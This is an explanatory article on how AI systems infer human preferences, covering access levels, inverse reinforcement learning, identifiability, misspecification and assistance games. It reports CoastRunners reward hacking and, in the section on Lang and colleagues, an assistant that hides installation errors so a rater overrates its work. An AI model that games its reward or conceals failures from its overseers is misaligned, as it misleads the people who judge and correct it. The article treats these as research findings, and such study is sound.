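# Levels of access to how a person forms preferences, and what each lets an AI infer

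## Three levels of access to how a person chooses

An AI system that acts for a person has to work out what she wants from whatever it can observe of her. A shopping site has a list of her purchases. A system that could test her in every possible situation would know what she would do in each. A perfect scan of her brain would add the mechanism behind her choices, and correct labels on the scan would add what each part of that mechanism is for. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called these last three cases black-box, white-box and structured white-box access in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), a post on an online forum for AI safety research. He wanted to know how much a machine could infer about human preferences from each kind of access.

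### Why an AI has to infer what a person wants

An AI doesn't need to infer a goal if someone writes it down. Programmers routinely do this in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, but it can go wrong even in small settings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which the learning agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles.

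*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article in the online journal Distill, starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. By "values" it means all of our detailed preferences, not just broad goals such as happiness or loyalty. Values are complex partly because they mix with facts. A rule that refers to gender only works if the system can recognise gender, and the article cites a finding by Buolamwini and Gebru that several commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. A system relying on such a classifier would apply even a fair rule unfairly. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces the training method of that name to this kind of difficulty, saying that researchers turned to human preferences in domains where they could not easily design a reward by hand.

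Another workaround is for the AI to copy the person, doing what she would do in each situation without needing to know why. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for wanting more than a copy. People often want the AI to do better than they do, to work in surroundings where nobody has watched them act, or to have a goal that someone can inspect. A statement of what a person wants is also usually much shorter than a list of what she does in every situation. And a faithful copy would reproduce her mistakes.

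### What people do, say and want

Suppose Mara keeps biscuits in a lockable tin. In the evening, she eats one if the tin is open, but doesn't look for the key if it is locked. Each morning, she says she wants to stop eating biscuits. Two natural stories could explain this. In the liking story, she likes biscuits and is content to go on eating them, and says she wants to stop because it is the polite or respectable thing to say. In the lapse story, she does want to stop, but lapses in the evening when the tin is open.

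Economists would call what Mara says her stated preference and what her choices indicate her revealed preference. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that neither is good enough. People often do not say what they really want, and inferring preferences from choices only works for someone who chooses rationally. Small changes in how a choice is presented should not affect a rational person, but they are known to change what people pick. Mara's lock may be such a change, because it leaves the biscuits the same and only adds a short search for a key.

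Companies run into the same gap. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations, used customers' DVD ratings, which are stated preferences. According to Gorman and Armstrong, Netflix later found revealed preferences more useful for its business and began measuring engagement, and eventually whether customers stayed. That is evidence about what helps the business, and only indirect evidence about what customers want. Gorman and Armstrong also describe an experiment in which researchers compared clicks on links with ratings by human judges. Some of the clicks came from people who were having trouble finding what they were looking for. The researchers called this "negative engagement", and a system built to maximise clicks would produce more of it. Behaviour can therefore mislead about the direction of a preference as well as its strength.

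### Policy, reward function and planner

Most of the theory on this subject uses a few terms from reinforcement learning. A person's policy is the full map from situations to what she does or says in them, including situations that will never arise. Mara's policy therefore includes both her morning remarks and what she would do if the tin were at a neighbour's house.

A reward function represents what a person wants by assigning a value to each combination of a situation and an action. Armstrong and Mindermann use values from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy π, written *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence and all of her limits. A pair (*p*, *R*) that yields the policy someone actually has is a decomposition of that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann work with a simplified person whose action depends only on the current situation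 and involves no chance, but they note that this loses little generality because the situation can include her whole history.

A belief is what a person takes to be true about the world. The planner-and-reward picture does not represent beliefs separately. If Mara ate her biscuits because she wrongly thought they were sugar-free, that error would be part of her planner, along with forgetfulness and a short planning horizon.

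A bias is a systematic departure from rational choice, unlike a random slip such as occasionally grabbing the wrong box of tea. One example is reliably abandoning yesterday's plan once a temptation is within reach, which psychologists call time-inconsistency. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Armstrong and Mindermann speak of hundreds of biases. Gorman and Armstrong describe irrationality in general as the distance between a person's planner and a perfectly rational one.

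Each story about Mara roughly decomposes her behaviour into a reward function and a planner. In the liking story, her planner works well, and her reward function gives some value to saying the proper thing and a positive value to biscuits, though not enough to make hunting for a key worthwhile. In the lapse story, her reward function favours stopping, but her planner fails whenever the tin is open. Under either pair, Mara eats a biscuit, doesn't look for a key and makes a resolution in the morning. Further observations of her might count against one of these pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour can identify a single reward function without assumptions about the planner.

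### The classification

Armstrong took his scheme from system identification, the engineering practice of modeling a system from records of its inputs and outputs. An engineer who wants to control a furnace might vary the fuel supply, record the temperature and fit an equation to the data. Armstrong credits Rebecca Gorman with the idea of applying this practice to the study of preferences, and says he is no expert in the field. Engineers already used the terms "black-box" and "white-box", and Armstrong coined "structured white-box".

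A commenter on the post restated the levels in terms of a robot's software. With black-box access, an investigator can run the program on any input and record the output, but she cannot look inside it. For Mara, this means that the AI could learn what she does in any situation, such as when the tin is open, when it is locked with the key on the lid, when a biscuit costs ten euros, or when a guest is watching. It could also learn how she would answer any question at any hour, including whether she still wants to stop when someone asks her in the evening. It would learn nothing about what goes on in her head between the situation and the response.

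White-box access is like stepping through a program's source code line by line after someone has replaced every name in it with a random string. The investigator can see that one module calls another and what passes between them, but she has no names to show what any module is for. An AI with this access to Mara could trace every signal from the sight of the tin to the movement of her hand. It might find a component that becomes active when the lid is up and reduces the activity of another component, which was active that morning while she was talking about giving up biscuits. Nothing in the tissue would label either component as a wish, an expectation or a habit. Nobody has this kind of access to a living human being, so for people this level is a theoretical limit, useful for asking what even perfect neuroscience would leave open.

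Under structured white-box access, the source code comes with well-chosen names. Armstrong draws this as a diagram whose boxes have labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector" (the part that decides what to do). Beliefs have their own box here, whereas the planner-and-reward picture includes them in the planner. An AI with this access to Mara would have the same wiring as before, and could also find the component labelled "preferences" and see what it contains about biscuits.

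Real cases mostly fall in between. Partial black-box access means knowing what someone does in only some situations. A month of footage from a kitchen camera would give this kind of access to Mara, and if the camera recorded only in the evenings, it would miss everything she says over breakfast. Any AI that learns from people's actual choices has only partial access, since no one lives through more than a small fraction of the situations that a policy covers. An AI can also know only part of the wiring, or only a few of the labels.

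Grey-box access is behaviour plus either a measurement of the mechanism, such as how long Mara hesitates before she lifts the lid, or an assumption about it. In system identification, Armstrong explains, the grey-box approach is to pick a class of models in advance and then use data on inputs and outputs to select among them. An investigator does the same by assuming that Mara gives too much weight to the next five minutes, then using what she does in the evenings to estimate how much too much. Both measurements and assumptions can narrow down the possible mechanisms, but assumptions are riskier because they might be false, whereas a measurement gives the AI evidence about Mara herself.

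People's access to one another does not fit a single level either. Armstrong describes it as a mixture of black-box and structured white-box. We observe what others do, and we also have a theory of mind, an everyday understanding of what goes on in other people, with which we automatically label what we see. When a speaker freezes on stage, the audience notices the silence and also takes the speaker to be afraid.

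### Access and knowledge

Access is what an investigator can get at, and knowledge is what she has worked out. Either can exceed the other. Someone who has a sealed program but hasn't had time to run it has full black-box access and knows nothing yet, while an investigator with a few weeks of partial access may guess the rest of the policy correctly.

Complete access to any one level gives complete knowledge of that level, at least in principle. With full black-box access, one could run every input and record every output. The same holds for the levels below, where anyone with the whole mechanism can compute the behaviour by running it. These computations might be impractically long, but they pose no theoretical problem. Armstrong finds the interesting theoretical problems in getting from partial access to full knowledge and in getting from one level to the next one up.

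Going from behaviour to mechanism is hard because many mechanisms produce the same behaviour. One can always add a part that has no effect on behaviour, such as a calculation whose result is discarded. A less trivial example is quantum mechanics, which physicists in the 1920s formulated in two ways, one using matrices and one using waves, that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent. This is also why a white-box model differs from white-box access. Anyone can write down a white-box model of Mara that reproduces her behaviour, but white-box access means seeing the mechanism she actually has.

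Engineers choose among these models according to their purpose, an approach Armstrong sums up as "go with what works". A straight line through the data is good enough for rough work but not for calibrating a particle detector. This approach does not carry over well to preferences. A model built on the liking story and one built on the lapse story might work equally well for predicting how many biscuits Mara will eat this week, or for getting her to eat fewer. But they have different implications for whether eating fewer would be good for her, which is what an AI that is supposed to serve her needs to know.

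Armstrong holds that observation can give an investigator white-box knowledge of the mechanism but not the labels, which have to come from judgements that someone puts in explicitly, such as that a red face and shouting are signs of anger.

### "True preferences"

The scheme suggests that a person has true preferences to be found at the highest level of access. As a working definition, these are the reward function that remains after correctly separating out her planner, with its false beliefs, biases and slips. Mara's true preferences include the evening biscuit in the liking story and stopping in the lapse story. Gorman and Armstrong sensibly exclude any preference that would not affect a person's actions in any conceivable circumstance.

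The definition is contested, mostly because of the word "correctly." To separate the planner from the reward function, someone has to decide which of Mara's acts are mistakes, and people who disagree about that will reach different conclusions about her true preferences.

There may also be no single reward function to find. Mara may sincerely want the biscuit in the evening after sincerely wanting to give up biscuits that morning. In *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum remarks, Armstrong takes human preferences to be inconsistent, and expects that someone whose AI told her what her true preferences were would deny it and insist on something subtly different. He also suggests that what we call our values are the parts of us that stay stable because humans are limited, and that different parts would be stable if people could modify themselves at will.

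The reader who supplied the software comparison raised a more basic doubt, that perhaps none of the robot's variables or functions corresponds to "preferences". The mechanism might contain quantities *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and preferences might be some function of these that only onlookers ever compute. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way we interpret the robot and one another, and adds that even the programmer's own labels need not be the clearest or most useful ones. He thinks they might still be a natural way to divide up the mechanism, once someone has worked to define preferences. If he is right, structured white-box access to Mara would depend on a definition as well as a very good scanner.

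## Inferring preferences from observed choices

An AI with black-box access sees a person's choices and has to infer from them what the person wants. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this field and its counterpart in economics, takes its statement of the problem from Ng and Russell (2000). They wanted reward functions partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to build agents that behave well in a particular domain.

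Because behaviour alone cannot identify a reward function, nearly all of this work assumes that the AI knows the planner. Even when this assumption is true, several reward functions usually fit the behaviour equally well, and a slight error in the assumed planner can lead the AI to infer a reward function far from what the person wants.

### Optimal and noisy choosers

Suppose Mara's tin is open one evening, and she can eat a biscuit or leave it. Call the starting situation *s*0, the situation after eating *s*1, and the situation after abstaining *s*2. Eating gives her a reward of 1 at once and 0 when she leaves *s*1 the next morning. Abstaining gives her 0 at once and 1 the next morning, when she is pleased with herself. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor called the discount, here 0.9. The return of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards. Eating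 has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and abstaining has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The simplest assumption about the planner is that it is optimal, so that Mara always takes the action with the highest return. She then eats a biscuit every time the tin is open. A more forgiving assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses better options more often but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability that she takes action *a* in situation *s* is

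π(*a* | *s*) = exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *b*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return she can expect if she takes *a* now and acts as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over every action *b* open to her. The number β sets how reliable she is. If β is 10, the difference of 0.1 between her two options leads her to eat on about 73% of evenings. If β is 30, she eats on about 95% of them, and as β approaches zero she might as well toss a coin.

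Both assumptions rule out the lapse story in advance, so an AI that uses either one will arrive at some version of the liking story however long it watches Mara. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but she still takes her best option most often. If Mara eats on most evenings when the tin is open, the AI must conclude that eating has the higher return for her. It can treat her morning resolutions only as something she finds rewarding to say.

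### Which reward functions the data can tell apart

Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the extent of this ambiguity for the most common kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function that takes the person's reward function and returns everything an observer would see with unlimited observations. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. A sensible learning algorithm will find a reward function in the right group, but the data cannot determine which one in that group is the person's.

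One source is better than another if its groups are finer, meaning that each of its groups fits entirely inside one of the other's. A nightly record of whether Mara ate a biscuit is at least as good as her total for the year, because anyone who has the record can work out the total. Some pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because each separates reward functions that the other groups together. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always gives finer groups than either gives alone.

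How the AI will use the reward function also determines which reward functions it can treat as interchangeable. If it only has to find the best course of action, it can group together all reward functions that recommend the same one. Ambiguity is harmless when each group of reward functions that can't be distinguished using the data fits inside one of these interchangeable groups.

### Potential shaping

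The most important kind of ambiguity is potential shaping. It assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every step from *s* to a new situation *s*′, where γ is the discount. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero wherever the process ends.

A potential of 10 at *s*1 and zero everywhere else changes the reward for eating the biscuit to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the reward for leaving *s*1 in the morning to 0 − 10 = −10. The return from eating is 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1, the same as before. The return from abstaining is still 0.9, because that path does not pass through *s*1. Mara would behave identically under both reward functions, but an AI that had learned the new one would conclude that she loves having eaten and hates the morning after.

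With a potential of −10, by contrast, eating now has a reward of −8 and the next morning has a reward of 10, for a return of −8 + 9 = 1. In this account Mara dislikes biscuits and eats them for the relief that follows. No number of observed evenings would help the AI decide between the three accounts, even though it has the right planner, discount and value of β.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's full policy leaves only two kinds of ambiguity, potential shaping and what they call *S*′-redistribution. The second arises when an action can have several outcomes. If Mara buys a bag in which each biscuit is equally likely to be ginger or chocolate, her behaviour depends only on the average value of the two. She would therefore behave the same way whether she valued both kinds at 1 or valued ginger at 3 and chocolate at −1.

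This is because such choices depend only on differences between the total values of the available actions, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. A change that raises all of those values equally in some situation therefore cannot be detected from the choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and to later work in machine learning. It stresses that the problem lies in the model of choice, so a better method of estimating the reward could not remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of situations and actions.

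Researchers who need a single answer usually add a normalisation, a rule that picks one representative from each group. One such rule sets every morning reward to zero. Applied to Mara, it turns all three accounts into the same reward function, with 1 for eating, 0.9 for abstaining and 0 afterwards. This is a convenient summary of her choices, but it omits her satisfaction the next morning, and would do so even if that were what she cared about most.

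The AI can infer much less from optimal behaviour. If Mara always eats, the AI learns that eating has the higher return, but abstaining could be worth 0.9 to her or −50. Any reward function that makes the same actions best in every situation will fit. The AI can infer even less when it sees only what she does and not her full policy. An optimal person never enters some situations that she could have entered, and her rewards there could be almost anything, as long as they are not high enough to make her enter. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries everything within reach, so the AI lacks evidence only about situations she could never reach.

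### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Instead of watching what a person does, an AI can show her two sequences of events and ask which she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly uses comparisons of this kind. The usual model of the answers is again a Boltzmann one, in which the probability of preferring sequence *A* to sequence *B* is

exp(β · *G*(*A*)) / (exp(β · *G*(*A*)) + exp(β · *G*(*B*))),

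where *G* is the return. A noiseless person would always choose the sequence with the higher return.

Skalse and colleagues show that a noisy person's answers carry more information than a noiseless person's. Suppose that β is 1 and someone asks Mara the same question many times. If she chooses *A* 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1, and if she chooses it 95% of the time, its return is higher by about 3. The AI can therefore infer how strongly she prefers *A* from how often she makes mistakes. A noiseless Mara would choose *A* every time in both cases, so the AI would learn only that she prefers *A*.

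A person's ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine what she should choose when chance is involved. Suppose Mara ranks a chocolate biscuit above a plain one and a plain one above nothing. Their values might be 2, 1 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. If she is offered a plain biscuit for certain or a 30% chance of a chocolate one, she should take the plain one in the first case, where the gamble is worth 0.6, and the gamble in the second, where it is worth 3. If her choices were noiseless, an AI could learn how far apart the values are by asking her to choose between gambles. By a result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, her answers would fix the value of each whole sequence except for the choice of zero point and unit.

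Noisy comparisons can even remove the ambiguity from potential shaping if the AI can ask about fragments of a sequence. If it can only ask about complete evenings and mornings, it still cannot tell the three accounts apart. For a fragment, it could ask Mara to compare eating a biscuit, with no morning after, to nothing happening. With β at 1, she would choose eating about 73% of the time if its reward is 1, nearly always if it is 10, and hardly ever if it is −8. However, people probably cannot judge such a fragment without thinking about what usually comes next.

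All of this depends heavily on the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of decision noise would not reveal how strong a preference is. If Mara picks the option she likes less on one question in twenty, whatever is at stake, then her choosing an option 95% of the time doesn't show how strongly she prefers it, but an AI that assumed Boltzmann noise would infer a strength anyway. The AI also has to know β. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the rewards can be undetectable if the assumed level of noise changes to match.

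### When the ambiguity matters

Observing a Boltzmann-rational person leaves some ambiguity about their reward function, but this is harmless if the AI acts in the same environment in which it learned. The remaining candidates differ only by potential shaping, which changes the return of every trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, and redistribution, which leaves expected rewards unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the learned reward function therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. After observing an optimal person, the AI can find the best policy but, except in trivial cases, cannot be sure how the other policies rank. This matters if the AI cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose another.

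The guarantee disappears when circumstances change. Suppose the shop alters its mixed bags so that 51% of the biscuits are ginger. The AI knows from the old bags that the two kinds have an average value of 1. Each kind could be worth 1, but ginger could also be worth −1,000 and chocolate 1,002, which would make the new bag worth −19.02. More extreme values could make the new bag worth any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if an action's consequences have changed at all, then for any expected value, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value.

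Changing the discount can cause similar errors through potential shaping. Under Mara's original rewards, eating is still better at a discount of 0.95, with a return of 1 against 0.95 for abstaining. Under the version with 10 and −10, eating now returns only 10 − 9.5 = 0.5, so an AI using that version would recommend abstaining. Even if the new discount is only 0.901, a potential of 1,000 is enough to reverse the recommendation. To measure such failures, Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions, ranging from 0 to 1, that is small exactly when the worst-case regret is small. Regret is the value lost by acting on a wrong reward function instead of the right one. Reward functions that were indistinguishable in the old setting can be at distance 1 after any change in the discount or in the consequences of actions, however slight.

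These are worst cases, and nobody seriously believes that Mara values a ginger biscuit at −1,000. A learning algorithm biased toward small or simple reward functions would not produce such numbers, and Skalse and Abate explain how to restrict the analysis to reward functions that are likely in the first place. The result about changed consequences also depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. Transfer can work in practice: *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes researchers who credit the method with great success in guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar environments. But where transfer works, it relies partly on the bias toward simple reward functions, which does not come from the observed choices, and the AI has no guarantee that Mara's preferences are simple in the same way.

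More varied data is a safer remedy. If Mara also shops somewhere that sells bags with 70% ginger biscuits, and her behaviour shows that she values those bags at 1.4, then only values of 2 for ginger and 0 for chocolate fit both shops. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that environments which differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes guarantee transfer, even if they do not determine the reward function completely. Adding another kind of data from the same environment usually helps less, since Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities there. An AI that can choose the tasks or questions could deliberately look for environments that differ enough.

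### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

So far the AI has had the right model of how Mara turns preferences into choices, but its model of a real person will never be entirely right. The standard models, for instance, leave out time-inconsistency and loss aversion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in such a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

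Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out which errors each assumption survives. Assuming optimality survives none. Assuming Boltzmann-rationality does better, but how much better depends on what the AI needs:

| What the AI needs from the learned reward function | Errors about the planner that do no harm if the AI assumes Boltzmann-rationality |
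|---|---|
| The best policies | Any error, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often |
| The correct ranking of all policies | A wrong value of β, and nothing else |

The condition for finding the best policies allows almost any pattern of mistakes, but it fails in the lapse story because Mara takes the worse action most often whenever the tin is open. An AI can therefore rely on the condition when a person is merely careless, but not when they have a regular weakness.

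Errors about the discount or about the consequences of actions are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard planners, even an arbitrarily small error of this kind can put the learned reward function at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, where two reward functions are almost unrelated. They find the result about the discount surprising, because researchers often choose its value fairly arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which value produced a given policy. The result about consequences should worry anyone studying real people, who plan with their own beliefs about what will happen. If Mara thinks the mixed bags are 55% ginger and the AI assumes she knows they are 50%, the AI has made this kind of error.

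Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead the AI. If someone's planner responds smoothly to her preferences, very different reward functions can produce nearly identical policies, so a tiny misreading of the policy may lead the AI to the wrong reward function. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. For example, Mara will eat biscuits on about half of her evenings whether she slightly prefers eating them or slightly prefers abstaining. Skalse and Abate concede that such reward functions may be unlikely and suggest excluding them, so this is the least alarming of their results.

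The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who tried inverse reinforcement learning with many models of choice from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models of choice may therefore help in typical cases, even if they can never rule out bad cases. An AI would need more than that to rely on its conclusions about a particular person.

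### When the AI does not know what the person saw

People choose based on what they believe is happening, so an AI that leaves out a person's beliefs will mistake them for preferences. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If a commuter avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, such a model would infer that she dislikes the bridge.

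Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem in training from human comparisons. In their example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer while a human rater judges its work from a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can show the error message or suppress it. If it suppresses the message, the rater sees a clean log and has to guess what happened. If she is not suspicious enough, she will prefer the clean log, and a training method that assumes she saw everything will learn that she wants errors suppressed.

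Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better to her. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real value to keep her from underestimating its work. In their example, it fills the log with details she would rather not read, because she might otherwise suspect it of skipping the job. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that, if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, any suboptimal policy that this kind of training favours over a truly best one must show at least one of the two failures.

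Telling the learning algorithm what the rater can see and what she believes on seeing it helps, but ambiguity can remain even if the AI models her beliefs perfectly. After a successful installation, the log is the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The rater's answers therefore reveal only the average value she gives to these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward function that gives an enormous value to succeeding with the messages switched off can fit her answers as well as the true one, and an AI that learned it would have a strong reason to switch them off. Potential shaping never causes this kind of harm while the task stays the same, because it doesn't change how whole courses of action compare.

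Lang and colleagues tested the repair, which takes account of what the rater can see, on a simulated rater in four small cases. It found the best behaviour in three, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the fourth case, both methods produced an AI that hid errors. Lang and colleagues also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the AI's model of the rater's beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. But the proof assumes that the rater's comparisons of what she believes happened follow the Boltzmann model, so it does not cover the errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

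### Acting on a set of reward functions

Because more than one reward function can fit the observed choices, an AI could keep the whole set instead of picking one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that the AI choose the output whose worst possible loss, over all the reward functions that fit, is smallest. The paper calls this loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task, and the AI can use it to judge whether it knows enough to go ahead. Existing methods typically pick an arbitrary reward function from the set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how bad the result could be.

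In one example, a simulated person, Alice, is on a three-lane road scattered with objects. Passing a ball is worth 0.7 to her, a triangle 0.2 and a square 0.1. The learner doesn't know these values and must estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the reward functions consistent with it implied values from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust method returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from the set could have been wrong by about 1.64.

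Halving the worst error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the learner still could not tell which way of driving Alice preferred. The method helps here mostly by making that clear. An AI that knew how little it had learned could ask for more feedback before acting on her behalf.

The guarantee also holds only if the true reward function is in the set, which again depends on the assumed planner. Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows weaker assumptions, such as that a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible return by no more than a stated amount. A larger allowance makes the AI less likely to exclude the person's true reward function, but it also makes the set larger and the answers vaguer. If Mara's evening lapses leave her far below the best possible return, an allowance large enough to include the lapse explanation would probably include the liking explanation as well.

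Other work extends the same approach to settings with several decision-makers, where each person's choices depend on what the others do. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the players' behaviour uniquely determines the reward function, and a way to estimate the whole set of candidates when it does not. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to recover a reward function that would lead a player to respond to the others in roughly the same way, rather than the exact one. Even this can be impossible if the learner has seen the players use only one fixed pair of policies.

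## Asking questions and setting up experiments

An AI that only watches a person can learn only from the situations that arise in her life. If Mara's tin is always open in the evening, the AI never sees what she does when it is locked. It could ask her, or it could lock the tin, leave the key on the lid and watch what she does.

Asking takes little effort, and it covers situations that would be slow or unkind to set up, such as what Mara would do if her doctor told her to give up sugar. But the AI learns only what she says she would do. If it sets up the situation instead, it sees an actual choice and can change one thing at a time. For example, it could offer each morning to keep the tin locked until the next day. If Mara accepts, the AI learns something it could not have learned from any number of evenings with the tin open. Both methods let the AI choose which part of Mara's policy to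 see, but neither reveals any of the mechanism behind it, so the AI's access is still black-box.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that well-chosen experiments can remove from ambiguity that will remain after any experiment. They assume that the person or animal under study behaves optimally and that the learner can observe that behavior in several environments. An environment here is everything about a task except the rewards, including which actions are available and where they lead.

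Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, doesn't change what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations therefore describe the same agent as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents, and by convention give the worst situation a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. They prove that any two reward functions that still differ after this rescaling would lead to different behaviour in at least one environment.

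Experiments also can't rule out that the agent cares about nothing. If every situation has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, so someone indifferent to everything could behave exactly as Mara does in every experiment. Amin and Singh set this possibility aside by requiring a learning algorithm to succeed only with agents who have some preference.

The remaining ambiguity arises because two reward functions can recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that walks through a grid to a square *x* by the shortest route. Its route doesn't show whether a second square, *y*, is worth nothing to it or worth something, though less than *x*. Moving the walls and observing the agent again can show which is true.

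For example, a mouse can walk to *x* or to *y*, each two steps away in opposite directions, and it collects a reward on every step it spends there. The discount factor is 0.8, and *x* gives a reward of 1 per step, so going to *x* has a return of 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. Going to *y* has a return of 1.6 if *y* gives 0.4 per step, and 0 if it gives nothing. The mouse goes to *x* in both cases. The experimenter then adds a wall that makes the route to *x* seven steps long, which lowers the return from going there to 0.8⁶ / (1 − 0.8), or about 1.31. The mouse now goes to *y* if *y* gives 0.4 per step, but still goes to *x* if *y* gives nothing.

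The experimenter can even measure the reward at *y* by varying the detour. A mouse that still goes to *x* when the route takes six steps but gives up when it takes seven must value *y* 0.33 to 0.41 times as much as *x*. But this measurement depends on knowing the discount. An experimenter who thought the discount was 0.9 would conclude from the same choices that the mouse valued *y* 0.59 to 0.66 times as much as *x*.

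Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can build any environment needs surprisingly few to estimate an agent's rewards. The experimenter first pairs off situations and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best situation, and similar rounds find the worst. In every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. If Mara would trade a plain biscuit for a 30% chance of her favourite and otherwise nothing, but not for any smaller chance, the plain biscuit is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (her favourite). With 1,000 situations, about 27 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01.

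The small number of experiments is a little misleading, because each one reveals what the agent would do in every situation. For a real person, 27 experiments would mean thousands of separate choices. The result also assumes that rewards depend only on the situation. If Mara's rewards can depend on the steps between situations, the ambiguity from potential shaping returns, and rearranging her surroundings will not remove it while the discount stays the same.

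Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5. After 25 random mazes, the largest error fell to 0.97. When the learner instead picked each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, it reached that level after 16 mazes and had an error of 0.27 after 25. Most of the improvement came from using several mazes rather than one.

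All of these agents were assumed to be optimal, and that assumption limits what an AI can learn from experiments just as it limits what it can learn from watching. If Mara accepts the offer to lock her tin, the AI cannot interpret this as protection against a lapse unless it already considers planners that lapse.

### When the person knows that the AI is learning

Unlike the mouse, which behaves as if nobody were trying to learn from it, Mara may know that her AI is watching and want it to get her preferences right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the reward given by the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The robot assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions and revises them as it sees her act,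 so she can choose her actions partly to teach it.

Suppose Mara buys biscuits on Monday and her AI buys them on the next six days without hearing from her again. The AI knows that her favourite is either ginger or chocolate and thinks both are equally likely. Her favourite is in fact ginger, so a day with ginger is worth 1 to her and a day with chocolate is worth 0. On Monday the shop also has a large mixed bag worth 1.1 to her. If she thinks only of Monday, she takes the mixed bag and the AI has to guess, so her expected total is 1.1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4.1. If she takes the ginger bag, she gets 0.1 less on Monday, but the AI buys ginger on the other six days and her total is 7.

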